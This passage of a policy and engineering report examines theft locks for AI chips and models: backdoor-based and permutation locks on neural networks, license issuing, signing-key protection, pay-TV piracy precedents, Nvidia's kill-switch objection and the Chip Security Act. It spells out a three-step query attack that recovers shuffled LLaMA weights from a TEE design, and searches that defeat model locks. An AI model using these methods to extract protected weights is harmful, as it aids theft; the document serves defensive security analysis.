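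A thief could also imitate the authorized hardware in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights, which might discourage a company trying to save money but would hardly disable a stolen model. Clifford and colleagues state that none of their methods provides security on its own. They also state that they did not design the methods to resist someone with physical access to the authorized hardware, which a thief would have after taking the server along with the weights.

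### The authority backdoor

In *Authority Backdoor* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Yang, Li and colleagues adapted a method that attackers use to plant hidden behavior in a model. They proposed deriving a three-by-three-pixel pattern from a fingerprint of the hardware and adding it to each picture. They trained a ResNet-18 on correctly labeled pictures with the pattern and randomly mislabeled pictures without it. The model scored 94.13% on CIFAR-10 with the pattern and 6.02% without it, compared with 94.23% for an ordinary model. The score without the pattern is below random guessing because the training taught the model to avoid the right answer.

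The researchers then attacked their own lock. They assumed that the thief knew a pattern existed but not what it looked like, and had a computer search for one that made the model accurate again. The search found a substitute that worked as well as the original, restoring accuracy to over 90% without reading any key from the hardware. A thief who saw a few authorized inputs wouldn't need to search, because the pattern is visible in each one.

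To stop the search, Yang and colleagues added random noise to the training pictures, which makes the model insensitive to small changes, including the attacker's pattern. The attack then reached only 14.18%, but the lawful owner's accuracy fell to 78.48%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of pictures, the owner's accuracy was 18.52%, compared with 56.27% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Few owners would accept that loss to protect against a possible theft.

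The evidence on retraining is limited. Yang and colleagues retrained a locked model on 100 ordinary pictures for ten passes and found almost no recovery, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. Someone able to steal a model could probably collect more than 100 examples of its task.

### A lock for language models

In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a lock on four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights, hundreds of times the size of ResNet18. They selected 256 to 8,192 of the intermediate values in one part of the network, favoring those with the most influence on the output. They then rearranged the weights so that the model works only if a small circuit on the accelerator shuffles those values into a matching secret order, which the key sets. With a 7,168-bit key, the lock added less than 0.1% to the computation.

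The right key leaves the model's output unchanged, so the four models should keep their original scores of 54.6% to 65.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Every version was unusable with wrong keys. The best attack returned at most 86% of the values to their original places when the lock shuffled 256 of them, and at most 38% when it shuffled 8,192. When the lock flipped signs instead, as HPNN does, the same attack recovered every key bit for one of the models.

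These results are the most encouraging of any network lock, but the researchers stopped each attack after two hours on a single workstation, and a thief could spend months. They also say that an attacker with enough computing power could train a replacement for the locked part by copying the behavior of a working model. In the 8-billion-weight model with the largest layers, the two weight tables on either side of the shuffle hold about 134 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Replacing such a small part should be much cheaper than training a new model.

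Li and colleagues also assume that the thief can't read the key from the accelerator. The key is a secret stored on the device, like the checking secrets in KeeLoq receivers. A thief who extracted it once could put the affected weights in the right order and run the model on any hardware.

| Lock | Model tested | With key | Without key | Best reported attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard lock | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 10% | Guess a 20-bit fingerprint in days or weeks |
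| Soft lock (half pruned) | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 76% | About 1% | Retraining restores most accuracy |
| Authority backdoor | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.13% | 6.02% | Search for a pattern restores over 90% |
| Authority backdoor with noise | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.48% | 14.34% | Same search reaches 14.18% |
| *LLA* | Language models, 4 to 8 billion weights | Unchanged | Unusable | 38% to 86% of values restored in two hours |

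None of these locks uses codes that change, so an issuer can't disable a stolen model by withholding the next code. The owner could rearrange the weights to fit a new key, but the thief's copy would still work with the old one. An issuer could release the key to each accelerator for short periods, as in the encryption scheme. The lock would then add protection if someone copied the weights out of memory without also getting the key.

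### Masks that repeat

Another approach lets an ordinary GPU do most of the computation without access to the real weights. The owner disguises the weights before giving them to the GPU, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor keeps the secret needed to use them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that a common shortcut can expose the whole model.

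They studied a design called TransLinkGuard, in which the owner shuffles the weights into a secret order. Before each protected multiplication, the TEE adds a list of random numbers, *m*, called a mask, to its own list of numbers, *a*, and puts the sum into the same order as the weights. Without the mask, an attacker could work out the order by comparing the list before and after shuffling. The GPU multiplies the masked list by the shuffled weights, which gives (*a* + *m*)*W*, where *W* is the original weights. The TEE then subtracts *mW* to get the correct result, *aW*.

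Calculating *mW* from scratch takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication the TEE was trying to avoid. For LLaMA-3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, it took more than 70 milliseconds per layer. With a prompt of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), the system needed 187 seconds to produce the first token of its answer. The shortcut is to prepare a few masks in advance, store the result of multiplying each by *W*, and mix them in random proportions:

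*m* = α<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>10</sub>*n*<sub>10</sub>

The TEE can mix the stored results in the same proportions to get *mW*. This cut the wait for the first token to 3.61 seconds. The proportions are new each time, but the ten stored masks stay the same, so an attacker who learns those masks needs only the proportions to work out all 14,336 numbers in a new mask.

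The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and can choose what goes into it. The attack has three steps:

1. Send the TEE a list of zeros about a dozen times. Each reply contains only a shuffled mask, and together the replies reveal every mask the TEE can make.
2. Build a filter that removes all such masks. If the columns of *Q* are ten perpendicular lists of length one that can be mixed to make any shuffled mask, the filter is *I* − *QQ*<sup>T</sup>, where *I* leaves a list unchanged.
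3. Send a list with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, then filter the reply. The result shows where the TEE moved that position. Repeat for all 14,336 positions.

Recovering a layer's secrets took about 6.2 minutes for LLaMA-3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. At 6.2 minutes each, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a test of school mathematics, the same as the original. It produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because the thief no longer had to use the TEE.

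Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of the design, not on a commercial product. They reasoned that TransLinkGuard would need stored masks to be fast enough for large models. But the attack already assumes a perfect TEE, so better tamper resistance would not prevent it.

A secure system therefore needs a new mask for every multiplication, just as a chip needs a new nonce for every license. Storing more masks only lengthens the attack proportionally, and a TEE with 128 megabytes of memory has room for at most about 56 per layer. Replacing all ten masks every hour, perhaps whenever the issuer renewed the weight key, would be almost as weak, because the secret order of the weights would stay the same. The attacker could learn the new masks with only about a dozen more queries and then continue from the same position.

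Using fresh masks made the system 37 to 55 times slower in the researchers' tests. The TEE could prepare single-use masks while the machine was idle, but it would still have to do the same arithmetic, and each token would use up about 2.4 megabytes of stored masks and results.

Fresh masks also don't protect the disguised weights themselves, which the attacker can study without querying the TEE. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on models that a company has adapted from a public one. The attack compares the disguised weights with the public originals, removes the disguise mathematically and reconstructs the private version, with no queries to the TEE or secrets from it. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) reports a related attack and argues that combining the usual disguises in other ways can't effectively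 hide the structure this attack exploits.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that TEEs are the only practical way to protect a language model while it runs. Given these attacks, it is safer to keep the whole model inside a protected GPU, where the owner needs neither disguised weights nor masks. A thief who has that GPU would have to break its physical protections, which are still the weakest part of the hardware on sale.

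## Running the issuer: license length, outages and lost keys

The issuer has to choose how long each license lasts, and the choice helps or hurts thieves and lawful owners alike. Once new licenses stop arriving, a chip that stays powered keeps running for

*R* = *r* + *sL*

where *r* is the time left on the current license, *s* is the number of unused licenses stored on the chip, and *L* is the length of each. For a thief, *R* is how long the stolen chip stays useful. For a lawful owner, it is the longest outage at the issuer that the chip can survive.

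Many short licenses serve the owner better than a few long ones. If a chip holds *s* spare licenses, each of length *L*, an outage that begins just as the current license runs out leaves the owner only *sL*. A thief gets the most time by stealing the chip soon after a renewal, when it has almost (*s* + 1)*L* left. One week-long spare therefore guarantees the owner seven days and gives a thief up to 14. Seven day-long spares guarantee the same seven days but give a thief at most eight, though the issuer has to sign seven times as many licenses.

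### Daily, weekly and monthly licenses

The table assumes one spare license on each chip. The last column assumes that a thief seizes 10,000 running accelerators, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is plausible for an H100.

| License | Outage the owner can survive | Longest use by a thief | Licenses per chip in five years | Requests per day for a million chips | Work from 10,000 seized chips |
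|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 1,825 | 1,000,000 | 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| 7 days | 7 days | 14 days | 261 | 143,000 | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days | 61 | 33,000 | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations |

A hijacker gains little even from monthly licenses. If a B300 accelerator lasts five years and sells for $137,500 on the black market, the 60 days of use from the current license and a spare are worth about $4,500. A hijacker who unplugs the chip loses the current license and gets only the spare, worth about $2,300. A company worried about truck robberies can therefore choose long licenses and avoid most of the trouble that outages cause.

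Seized data centers are a stronger reason for short licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions a proposed initial ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for training a model, above which regulators would look more closely. Before they stopped, the seized chips in the table could perform twice as many operations as that ceiling with monthly licenses, or about half as many as the ceiling with weekly ones. Smuggling is another reason for weekly licenses if each renewal includes a location check.

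### Fuses and power cuts

The hardware may not allow the length that the issuer wants. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a little slower than the speed assumed earlier, Petrie's sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts

10<sup>15</sup> / (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

That is too short for a chip with 100 spare fuses. To last five years, such a chip needs the 18-day licenses calculated earlier, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles each. With ten fuses, each license has to last six months.

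Restarts make the shortage worse, because each one wastes the rest of the current license and burns another fuse. If a chip restarts *k* times a year at random moments, and *L* is in years, the average number of licenses it uses per year is

*k* / (1 − *e*<sup>−*kL*</sup>)

A chip with 100 fuses to last five years can use 20 licenses a year. If it restarts four times a year, each license needs to last about 20 days. If it restarts monthly, each needs to last 28 days. At 20 restarts a year, no license is long enough. Once the fuses run out, the chip has to stop for good or switch to fresh nonces. The chip could avoid losing unused cycles in a power cut by saving them, but it would need rewritable memory that a thief can't alter.

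The fresh-nonce design in Petrie's 2025 paper doesn't use up fuses, but a power cut leaves the whole data center idle until new licenses arrive. For network outages, he proposes licenses that last for days, which gives operators time to find another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. That works only while the chips stay powered, so a storm that cut both the power and the network would leave them idle after the power returned. A site with 10,000 chips, each with 1,000 blocks, would have to send out about 160 megabytes of nonces, which is easy over a satellite link but slow by courier.

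Backup power is the safest remedy for power cuts, because a stored license that still works after one would also work for a thief who unplugged the chip.

### Handling requests, thefts and mistakes

The issuer's daily work could run as follows:

1. The manufacturer registers each chip's device number and the public key that checks its signed reports. The issuer links the chip to a buyer and sends the first license once the buyer confirms delivery.
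2. The owner requests a renewal, and the issuer checks that the request really comes from the registered owner.
3. The issuer looks for the chip on its list of reported thefts and checks any other conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on the chip's location, its reported activity or its compliance with limits built into the chip.
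4. If everything is in order, the issuer signs a license. The manufacturer can deliver it from its existing servers, as Petrie suggests, which spares the issuer much of the technical work.
5. If something is wrong, the issuer refuses, tells the registered owner why, and offers a way to appeal.

The second step needs more care than in Petrie's simplest version, where owners email a list of device numbers. Anyone holding a chip can read its device number, so knowing the number doesn't show that the requester is the owner. A thief who also has the owner's login could keep renewing the license until someone reports the theft, and that delay adds to *R*. Oakland police learned of the hijacked Nvidia shipment 15 days after the truck left, which is longer than the 14 days in the weekly row of the table.

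False theft reports are a danger too, because anyone who can file one can shut down a competitor's data center. If the issuer doubts a report, it can send one-day licenses while it investigates. This lets an honest owner keep working, though it also gives a real thief a few more days of use.

Ordinary errors will be more common than sabotage. NVIDIA's release notes for its virtual GPU software describe lawful customers who can't get a license because their computer's clock differs from the license server's by more than ten minutes, often because one of the two clocks failed to adjust for daylight saving time. The limit is meant to stop customers from turning back the clock. A chip lock that uses nonces or counters avoids this fault but will have others. If an issuer handles 143,000 renewals of weekly licenses a day and wrongly refuses one in a thousand, it locks out 143 lawfully held chips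 a day. If each chip has a spare license, the issuer has a week to correct the mistake before any of them stops.

Refusing a license doesn't permanently damage a chip, so the issuer can restore it by sending the next license. O'Gara and colleagues also consider letting an unlicensed chip run at reduced capacity, which would help its owner save work and diagnose the fault. But a thief could also use stolen chips at that capacity indefinitely. At 1% of normal speed, 10,000 stolen chips would do the work of 100 chips at full speed.

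### Sites without internet

Nvidia already runs an issuer that serves isolated sites, although its licenses only unlock software features and the chip works without a license. The user guide for NVIDIA's License System describes two kinds of server, one in the cloud and one inside the customer's data center. An administrator at an isolated site downloads licenses from a web portal and loads them onto the local server by hand. The customer can link up to nine local servers so that another takes over when one fails. If there are only two and one fails, the other is a single point of failure until someone repairs the first.

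The local server's license file is valid for three years. That is convenient for software customers but far too long for a theft lock, because a thief who seized the building would take the server along with the chips. A local issuer for locked chips should be able to authorize only a few days of work at a time, and the owner should keep it in a different building.

### Stockpiled licenses

An owner can keep a chip running past a planned cutoff by saving licenses. Suppose the issuer sends one sample license a week to a chip that runs only half the time. After a year the chip has about 26 unused licenses, enough for nearly six months of constant work after the issuer stops sending them.

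Petrie's remedy is for the chip to sign a report of the licenses it has used. The issuer can then send a new one only if

licenses issued − licenses used ≤ permitted spares

An owner can't cheat by sending an old report, because it would show fewer licenses used. To exaggerate the number, the owner would have to forge the chip's signature, which requires the chip's private attestation key. An isolated site can send its reports out on the same drive that brings licenses in.

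Fresh nonces prevent an owner from storing licenses but not from building up allowance. In Petrie's 2025 design, each accepted license adds to the block's counter, and the block can then issue another nonce. An owner who expected to lose access to licenses could repeat this many times. The small counters that would limit a thief who glitches the chip would also prevent this. Without them, the issuer should limit the total hours it grants each chip per day.

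### Protecting the signing key

An attacker who steals the issuer's private signing key can make valid licenses for every chip that accepts that key, and one who destroys every copy of it permanently disables those chips. This makes the issuer a better target than any data center, and neither attack requires the attacker to have any accelerators.

The attacker may not need the key. In South Africa, the power company Eskom sells coded tokens that customers load onto prepaid electricity meters, much as an owner would load licenses onto a chip. In December 2024, Eskom disclosed that a breach of its vending system had produced fraudulent tokens (SAnews, *'No new breaches' on Eskom vending system*, 2026). Mawson (2025), in *Eskom makes gains in containing electricity breach*, reports that staff were suspected of collusion and that Eskom claimed to have largely resolved the problem by September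 2025. According to TechCentral, Eskom could not estimate its exposure because it didn't know how many working tokens were in circulation or how much electricity each was worth.

A hardware security module (HSM) signs what an authorized computer sends it, so keeping the key in one would not stop this kind of fraud by itself. The issuer should program the module to sign only for registered chips, limit each chip's total, and keep a record that an outside auditor compares with the approved requests. Nonces also limit the damage, because a fraudulent license for one nonce works once, on one block.

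Staff can also defeat the protections around an HSM. *Tamper Resistance* explains that banks split their master keys into two or three parts and gave each part to a different department, so that no one person had the whole key. But managers often handed all the parts to the maintenance engineer to save trouble. One dishonest engineer had the managers type the parts into a laptop that recorded every keystroke.

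### Signing by several parties

A stronger arrangement gives separate organizations their own keys and requires several of them to approve each license. Petrie proposed this in both papers, with two-thirds of the approved regulators as one possible threshold. If every organization had to sign, losing a single key would be enough to stop new licenses.

Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that the world's main association of cryptographers could not recover the result of its 2025 election because one of three trustees lost his part of the decryption key. Counting the votes required all three parts. The association decided to repeat the vote with a system that requires any two of the three. One commenter pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent, and another recommended requiring three out of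 five.

The comparison below assumes that each party has a 1% chance each year of having its key stolen and a 1% chance of losing it, and that all these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Three of five is the best of these for a chip lock. It survives the loss of any two keys, and two dishonest parties can't sign alone. But the percentages depend on the key holders being independent. Five organizations that bought the same faulty HSM could lose all five keys to one attack.

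At the scale Petrie assumed when he chose the length of his nonces, the issuer would have to sign about 23,000 licenses a second. Asking five organizations to approve each one would be slow and fragile. They could instead approve a daily list of chips and allowances, and HSMs could sign individual licenses within that list. But an attacker who broke an HSM could still copy its working key, so this arrangement loses part of the protection in the table.

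To prevent loss, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. An HSM's keys need backups even if nobody attacks it. According to *Tamper Resistance*, just changing the batteries in early modules erased the keys. If an issuer lost its working key, the allowance on each chip would determine how long the issuer had to restore a backup before lawful owners' machines began to stop.

Petrie also recommends separate keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips came in 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000 of them. The issuer has to keep the 20 keys in different places so that a thief who broke into one vault couldn't take them all. This advice is hard to combine with his preference for wiring the verification key into the circuit, because every chip made from the same pattern has the same wiring. The manufacturer would have to change part of the pattern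 for each batch, or write the key into fuses and accept the risk that the fuses hold a wrong key.

### How satellite television recovered from broken cards

Satellite broadcasters have repeatedly had to recover from such breaks. Each subscriber's smart card, a plastic card containing a small computer, unlocked the channels they had paid for. Some early systems unlocked every channel and later sent messages canceling the ones a customer hadn't bought. According to *Tamper Resistance*, pirates put a device between the card and the receiver to discard those messages, just as a thief could shield a chip from an "off" command.

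Broadcasters then gave each card several keys or algorithms and used only some of them. When pirate cards appeared, the broadcaster sent a command that switched genuine cards to unused keys or algorithms, and the pirates' customers lost service until someone repeated the attack. This worked until Oliver Kömmerling found a way to damage a card's instruction circuits so that the card read out its whole memory, including the unused keys.

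Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, proposed spreading the keys around. Each card would have ten keys, one from each of ten groups of 30. After a break, the broadcaster would send the new working key encrypted under the keys that pirates had not extracted. If they had opened 20 cards, the share of genuine cards with no safe key left would be

(1 − (1 − 1/30)<sup>20</sup>)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.08%

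That is about 8,000 cards out of 10 million. An accelerator's issuer doesn't need such a pool because it sends each chip its own license. But designers must still follow Kuhn's broader advice and plan recovery before the system goes on sale.

The US broadcaster DirecTV attacked pirate cards directly. In July 1999, according to the Department of Justice, it disabled the pirated cards that undercover customs agents had sold through a website. Its best-known countermeasure came on Sunday, January 21, 2001, against "H" cards, which had come with receivers from late 1996 to early 1999. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes how the attack developed, relying on sources among the pirates:

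1. DirecTV broadcast a program that searched for altered cards and damaged their software.
2. Pirates made their cards read-only so that the program couldn't change them.
3. DirecTV sent a few bytes to every card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. The pirates had to accept the bytes to keep watching.
4. After 63 such updates, the bytes formed a program. On January 21, DirecTV triggered it, and it wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that nobody could rewrite.

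DirecTV would not say how it had done this, and other pirate accounts differ on which part of the memory it damaged. Estimates of how many hacked cards it hit also vary. A pirate website quoted in Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* claimed 75% to 80%, and the Los Angeles Business Journal put the number at hundreds of thousands.

The pirates recovered by keeping the cards away from the broadcast. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* describes a personal computer that imitated a genuine card and worked around the damaged memory. One pirate site's operator expected this to work until DirecTV stopped broadcasting the signal for H cards. DirecTV's spokesman told the Los Angeles Business Journal that such countermeasures were "a short-term solution".

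The lasting remedy was to replace the cards. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that DirecTV's later switch to a fourth generation of cards involved more than 15 million cards over six months and cost "several tens of millions of dollars". Each card cost less than $10. Subscribers saw a message on their screens, changed the card and called an automated number. Once everyone had switched, DirecTV could turn off the old signal.

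### Replacing a key in chips already sold

An accelerator's issuer can't recover this way. Replacing a million accelerators at $35,000 each would cost $35 billion. DirecTV could also keep attacking pirates because they needed its broadcasts, which could carry new countermeasures. But an accelerator needs only a valid license, so someone with the stolen signing key can issue one and never connect the accelerator to the issuer again.

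Updating the verification key has the same weakness. A manufacturer can replace a key stored in firmware, but the issuer can't force owners to install the update once they can get forged licenses elsewhere. Thieves and smugglers would keep the old key, so only honest owners would install the update.

The chip would therefore have to retire old keys without an order from the issuer. A manufacturer could build in five verification keys and a one-way count of used licenses. With 100 fuses and 18-day licenses, the first key would work for licenses 1 to 20, the second for 21 to 40, and so on. Each key would last about a year of constant use. The chip would also have to reject any license for more than 18 days, or a thief could forge one that lasted forever. Anyone who stole the first signing key could then run a chip for at most a year before needing the second, which the issuer would keep offline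 in a vault until it was due for use. Chips built later would need a newer set of keys, because a new chip that started with the stolen key would give its holder another year.

It wouldn't help a thief to read the later keys out of the chip, as Kömmerling did with smart cards, because they are public keys. The thief would have to stop the count from rising, so the chip needs the same check for burned fuses as a hash-chain lock does.

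## Deciding whether to require the lock: deterrence, trust and law

A lock can fail to reduce theft even if nobody breaks it, because thieves may not know about it or may earn enough from the rest of the stolen cargo. A lock that works also gives whoever controls it the power to stop other people's computers. In early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring a way to trace exported AI chips, but not a way to disable them.

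### Whether locks deter thieves

Nobody has measured how a license lock affects chip theft, because no accelerator on sale has one. The closest precedent is the activation lock on smartphones, which stops anyone from setting up a stolen phone without the owner's password. In the months after Apple introduced its version in September 2013, officials in New York, San Francisco and London reported that iPhone thefts had fallen while thefts of Samsung phones, most of which had no such lock yet, had risen.

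The contrast with Samsung makes a general fall in street crime a less likely explanation for the change, but other explanations remain. Samsung may have had more phones in use, or thieves may have switched brands, in which case the lock protected iPhone owners without reducing theft overall. The figures were simple before-and-after counts, and some of the officials who published them were campaigning for locks. The figures are reasonable evidence that a lock protects the products that have it, but weak evidence that it reduces total theft.

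A lock could deter chip thieves more or less than it deters phone thieves. Chip thieves often have a buyer before the theft, and a buyer who knows the hardware would quickly stop paying full price for locked accelerators. But that buyer could also afford to attack the lock, unlike someone buying a used phone.

The rest of the load matters too. Suppose accelerators make up 80% of the value of the $11.4 million Oakland shipment, and a buyer pays 10% of the normal price for locked ones. The load would still be worth

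$11.4 million × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ $3.2 million

This is a 72% cut, but $3.2 million may still attract a gang with a disguised truck. The percentages are illustrative, and a company could substitute its own.

Measuring the lock's effect on theft would take data from many companies. If a company loses an average of ten truckloads a year, it will lose seven or fewer in about 22% of years by chance alone, so a drop to seven after it adopts the lock would be weak evidence that the lock works. A drop to four or fewer would be more convincing, since that would happen by chance in only about 3% of years. Insurers could pool their records and compare locked and unlocked loads on the same routes.

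### Nvidia's objection and the replies

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and in August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which repeats the denial and rejects the proposals.

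Nvidia argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company objects to controls that can disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent, and compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

Supporters of chip tracking reply that the software they want is not a back door, because it is open rather than hidden. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, makes this case in *The Chip Security Act*, but only for software that reports a chip's location, and it agrees with Nvidia that chips should not have kill switches. Part of its argument still applies to a license lock, because a manufacturer can publish how the check works, show the owner how much allowance is left, and sell the chip only to buyers who accept the terms.

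Openness addresses the objection about secrecy, but it doesn't remove the single point of failure. Nvidia already has one in the key that signs its firmware, since an attacker with that key could write firmware that disables a chip. But that attacker would have to install the firmware on each machine. With a deadman switch, an attacker who prevents the issuer from issuing licenses eventually stops every chip without touching any of them. Spare licenses and several independent signers reduce this risk but don't remove it, so Nvidia's objection is strongest on this point.

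Nvidia cites the historical example of the Clipper chip, which had a secret algorithm and a back door for the US government. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found that only a 16-bit checksum protected the data field that gave the government access. A user could try false fields until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts, and then encrypt messages that the government could not read through the back door.

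The Center for AI Safety Action Fund considers the comparison with Clipper misguided, because location software can't read anyone's data and needs no new hardware. A license lock can't read data either, but it gives an outsider power over the device, as Clipper did, and its strongest versions need new hardware. Clipper is therefore a fair warning about secret designs and buyers' trust, though not about privacy. Blaze's attack would not work on a license with a full-length signature, because the signature is far too long to guess.

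Nvidia also lists critical uses of its GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. A lock could exempt these devices and cover only accelerators made for data centers, but a hospital may still depend on software that runs in a data center. Longer licenses for data centers that run such software would help. As calculated earlier, even monthly licenses give a hijacker only a few thousand dollars of use per chip.

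In the H20 dispute, China questioned Nvidia over a kill switch that the company says doesn't exist. A foreign government would have much better grounds for suspicion if the chips really did stop whenever an American issuer withheld a license, and its companies might buy other chips. Better engineering can't solve this problem. The Action Fund argues that location checks would increase exports, because the US could sell to countries it now considers risky. That argument would be harder to make for a license lock, because buyers might fear a shutdown for political reasons.

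### Who should be able to refuse a license

Nvidia rejects the comparison with "find my phone" because that feature is optional and the user controls it. A lock against theft could also be optional and controlled by the owner. The manufacturer would hold the licensing key until delivery and then hand control to the buyer, who would issue licenses for their own chips. A thief would still need a license, and no government or manufacturer could refuse one to the rightful owner. This works only if the manufacturer also can't replace the license check with a firmware update that the owner hasn't approved.

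A lock controlled by the chips' owner does nothing about smuggling, because the smuggler is often the owner. A regulator who wants to stop diverted chips from working has to give someone else the power to refuse authorization, which Nvidia and China object to. Much of the dispute is therefore about export control, and a company that only wants to protect its shipments from theft can avoid that part.

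| Who can refuse | Stops thieves | Stops a dishonest owner | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Yes | No | The owner loses the key, or keeps control after selling the chip |
| The manufacturer | Yes | Yes, if it learns of the diversion | Pressure on customers; government orders |
| One government | Yes | Yes, if it learns of the diversion | Political shutdowns; foreign buyers leave |
| Several independent parties | Yes | Yes, if enough of them agree | Slow decisions or deadlock |

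A manufacturer could promise in its contracts to refuse licenses only when the registered owner reports a theft. That promise would protect customers from the manufacturer, but a government could order the manufacturer to break it.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, shows how hard the decisions could be. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company after someone blocked some inspections of its shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Megaspeed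 denies wrongdoing.

Both measures limit new sales, but the chips Megaspeed already has keep running. An issuer could have stopped those chips too, acting on the same unproven suspicion and cutting off any innocent customers using them. A theft report from the registered owner can justify refusing a license immediately. When the issuer suspects the owner, it should have to give written reasons and keep sending short-term licenses until someone independent has heard the owner's side.

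### Finding a chip is not disabling it

The best-known method of locating a chip, *ping-based location verification*, is the timed reply that CNAS suggested combining with licenses. If the reply takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, then

distance from the server ≤ *ct* / 2

A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds must be within 1,800 kilometers of it. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be in mainland China. The 12-millisecond limit leaves plenty of time for ordinary network delays.

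The Action Fund states that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. To prove that a chip is that close, a server would have to receive its reply within about 0.54 milliseconds. This is hard because light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Even over a straight cable with no other delays, the chip would have to be within about 33 miles of the server to reply in time, so this precision would require many more trusted servers.

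Location software reports where a chip is but does not stop it from working. The Action Fund presents this as reassurance, but it makes the software alone nearly useless against a hijacker. If a thief never installs the software, the owner learns only that the chip has stopped replying. A country-level check would also pass a chip stolen in Oakland and used in Los Angeles. To disable a chip, the issuer has to make the chip's next license depend on its location reply.

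Nvidia now requires some customers to use location software. In early November 2026, it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence system if they want to be official partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). By default, the system did not share a chip's location with Nvidia or the US government. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in GPU computing. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that these customers will be able to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

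The system covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, fewer than the 140,000 chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, by an estimate the Action Fund cites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. The data-collection software runs on the customer's server, according to Converge Digest, so a thief who erases the server also erases the software. The announcement describes no way for Nvidia to disable a chip.

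The announcement weakens the claim that tracking can't work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They were talking about tracking, so their remark isn't evidence that a license lock is feasible.

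### The Chip Security Act

As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The House passed its version of the annual defense authorization bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely* reported that a Senate version included the act by mid-November. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites people familiar with the talks who said negotiators had made minimal changes. Congress had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

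The most detailed recent text is the one that Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* on June 28. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies export. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern. It could be any of the following:

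- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by a trusted company, usually one based in the United States, that it still has all the chips;
- ping-based location verification through software or firmware;
- another method that gives Commerce similar confidence.

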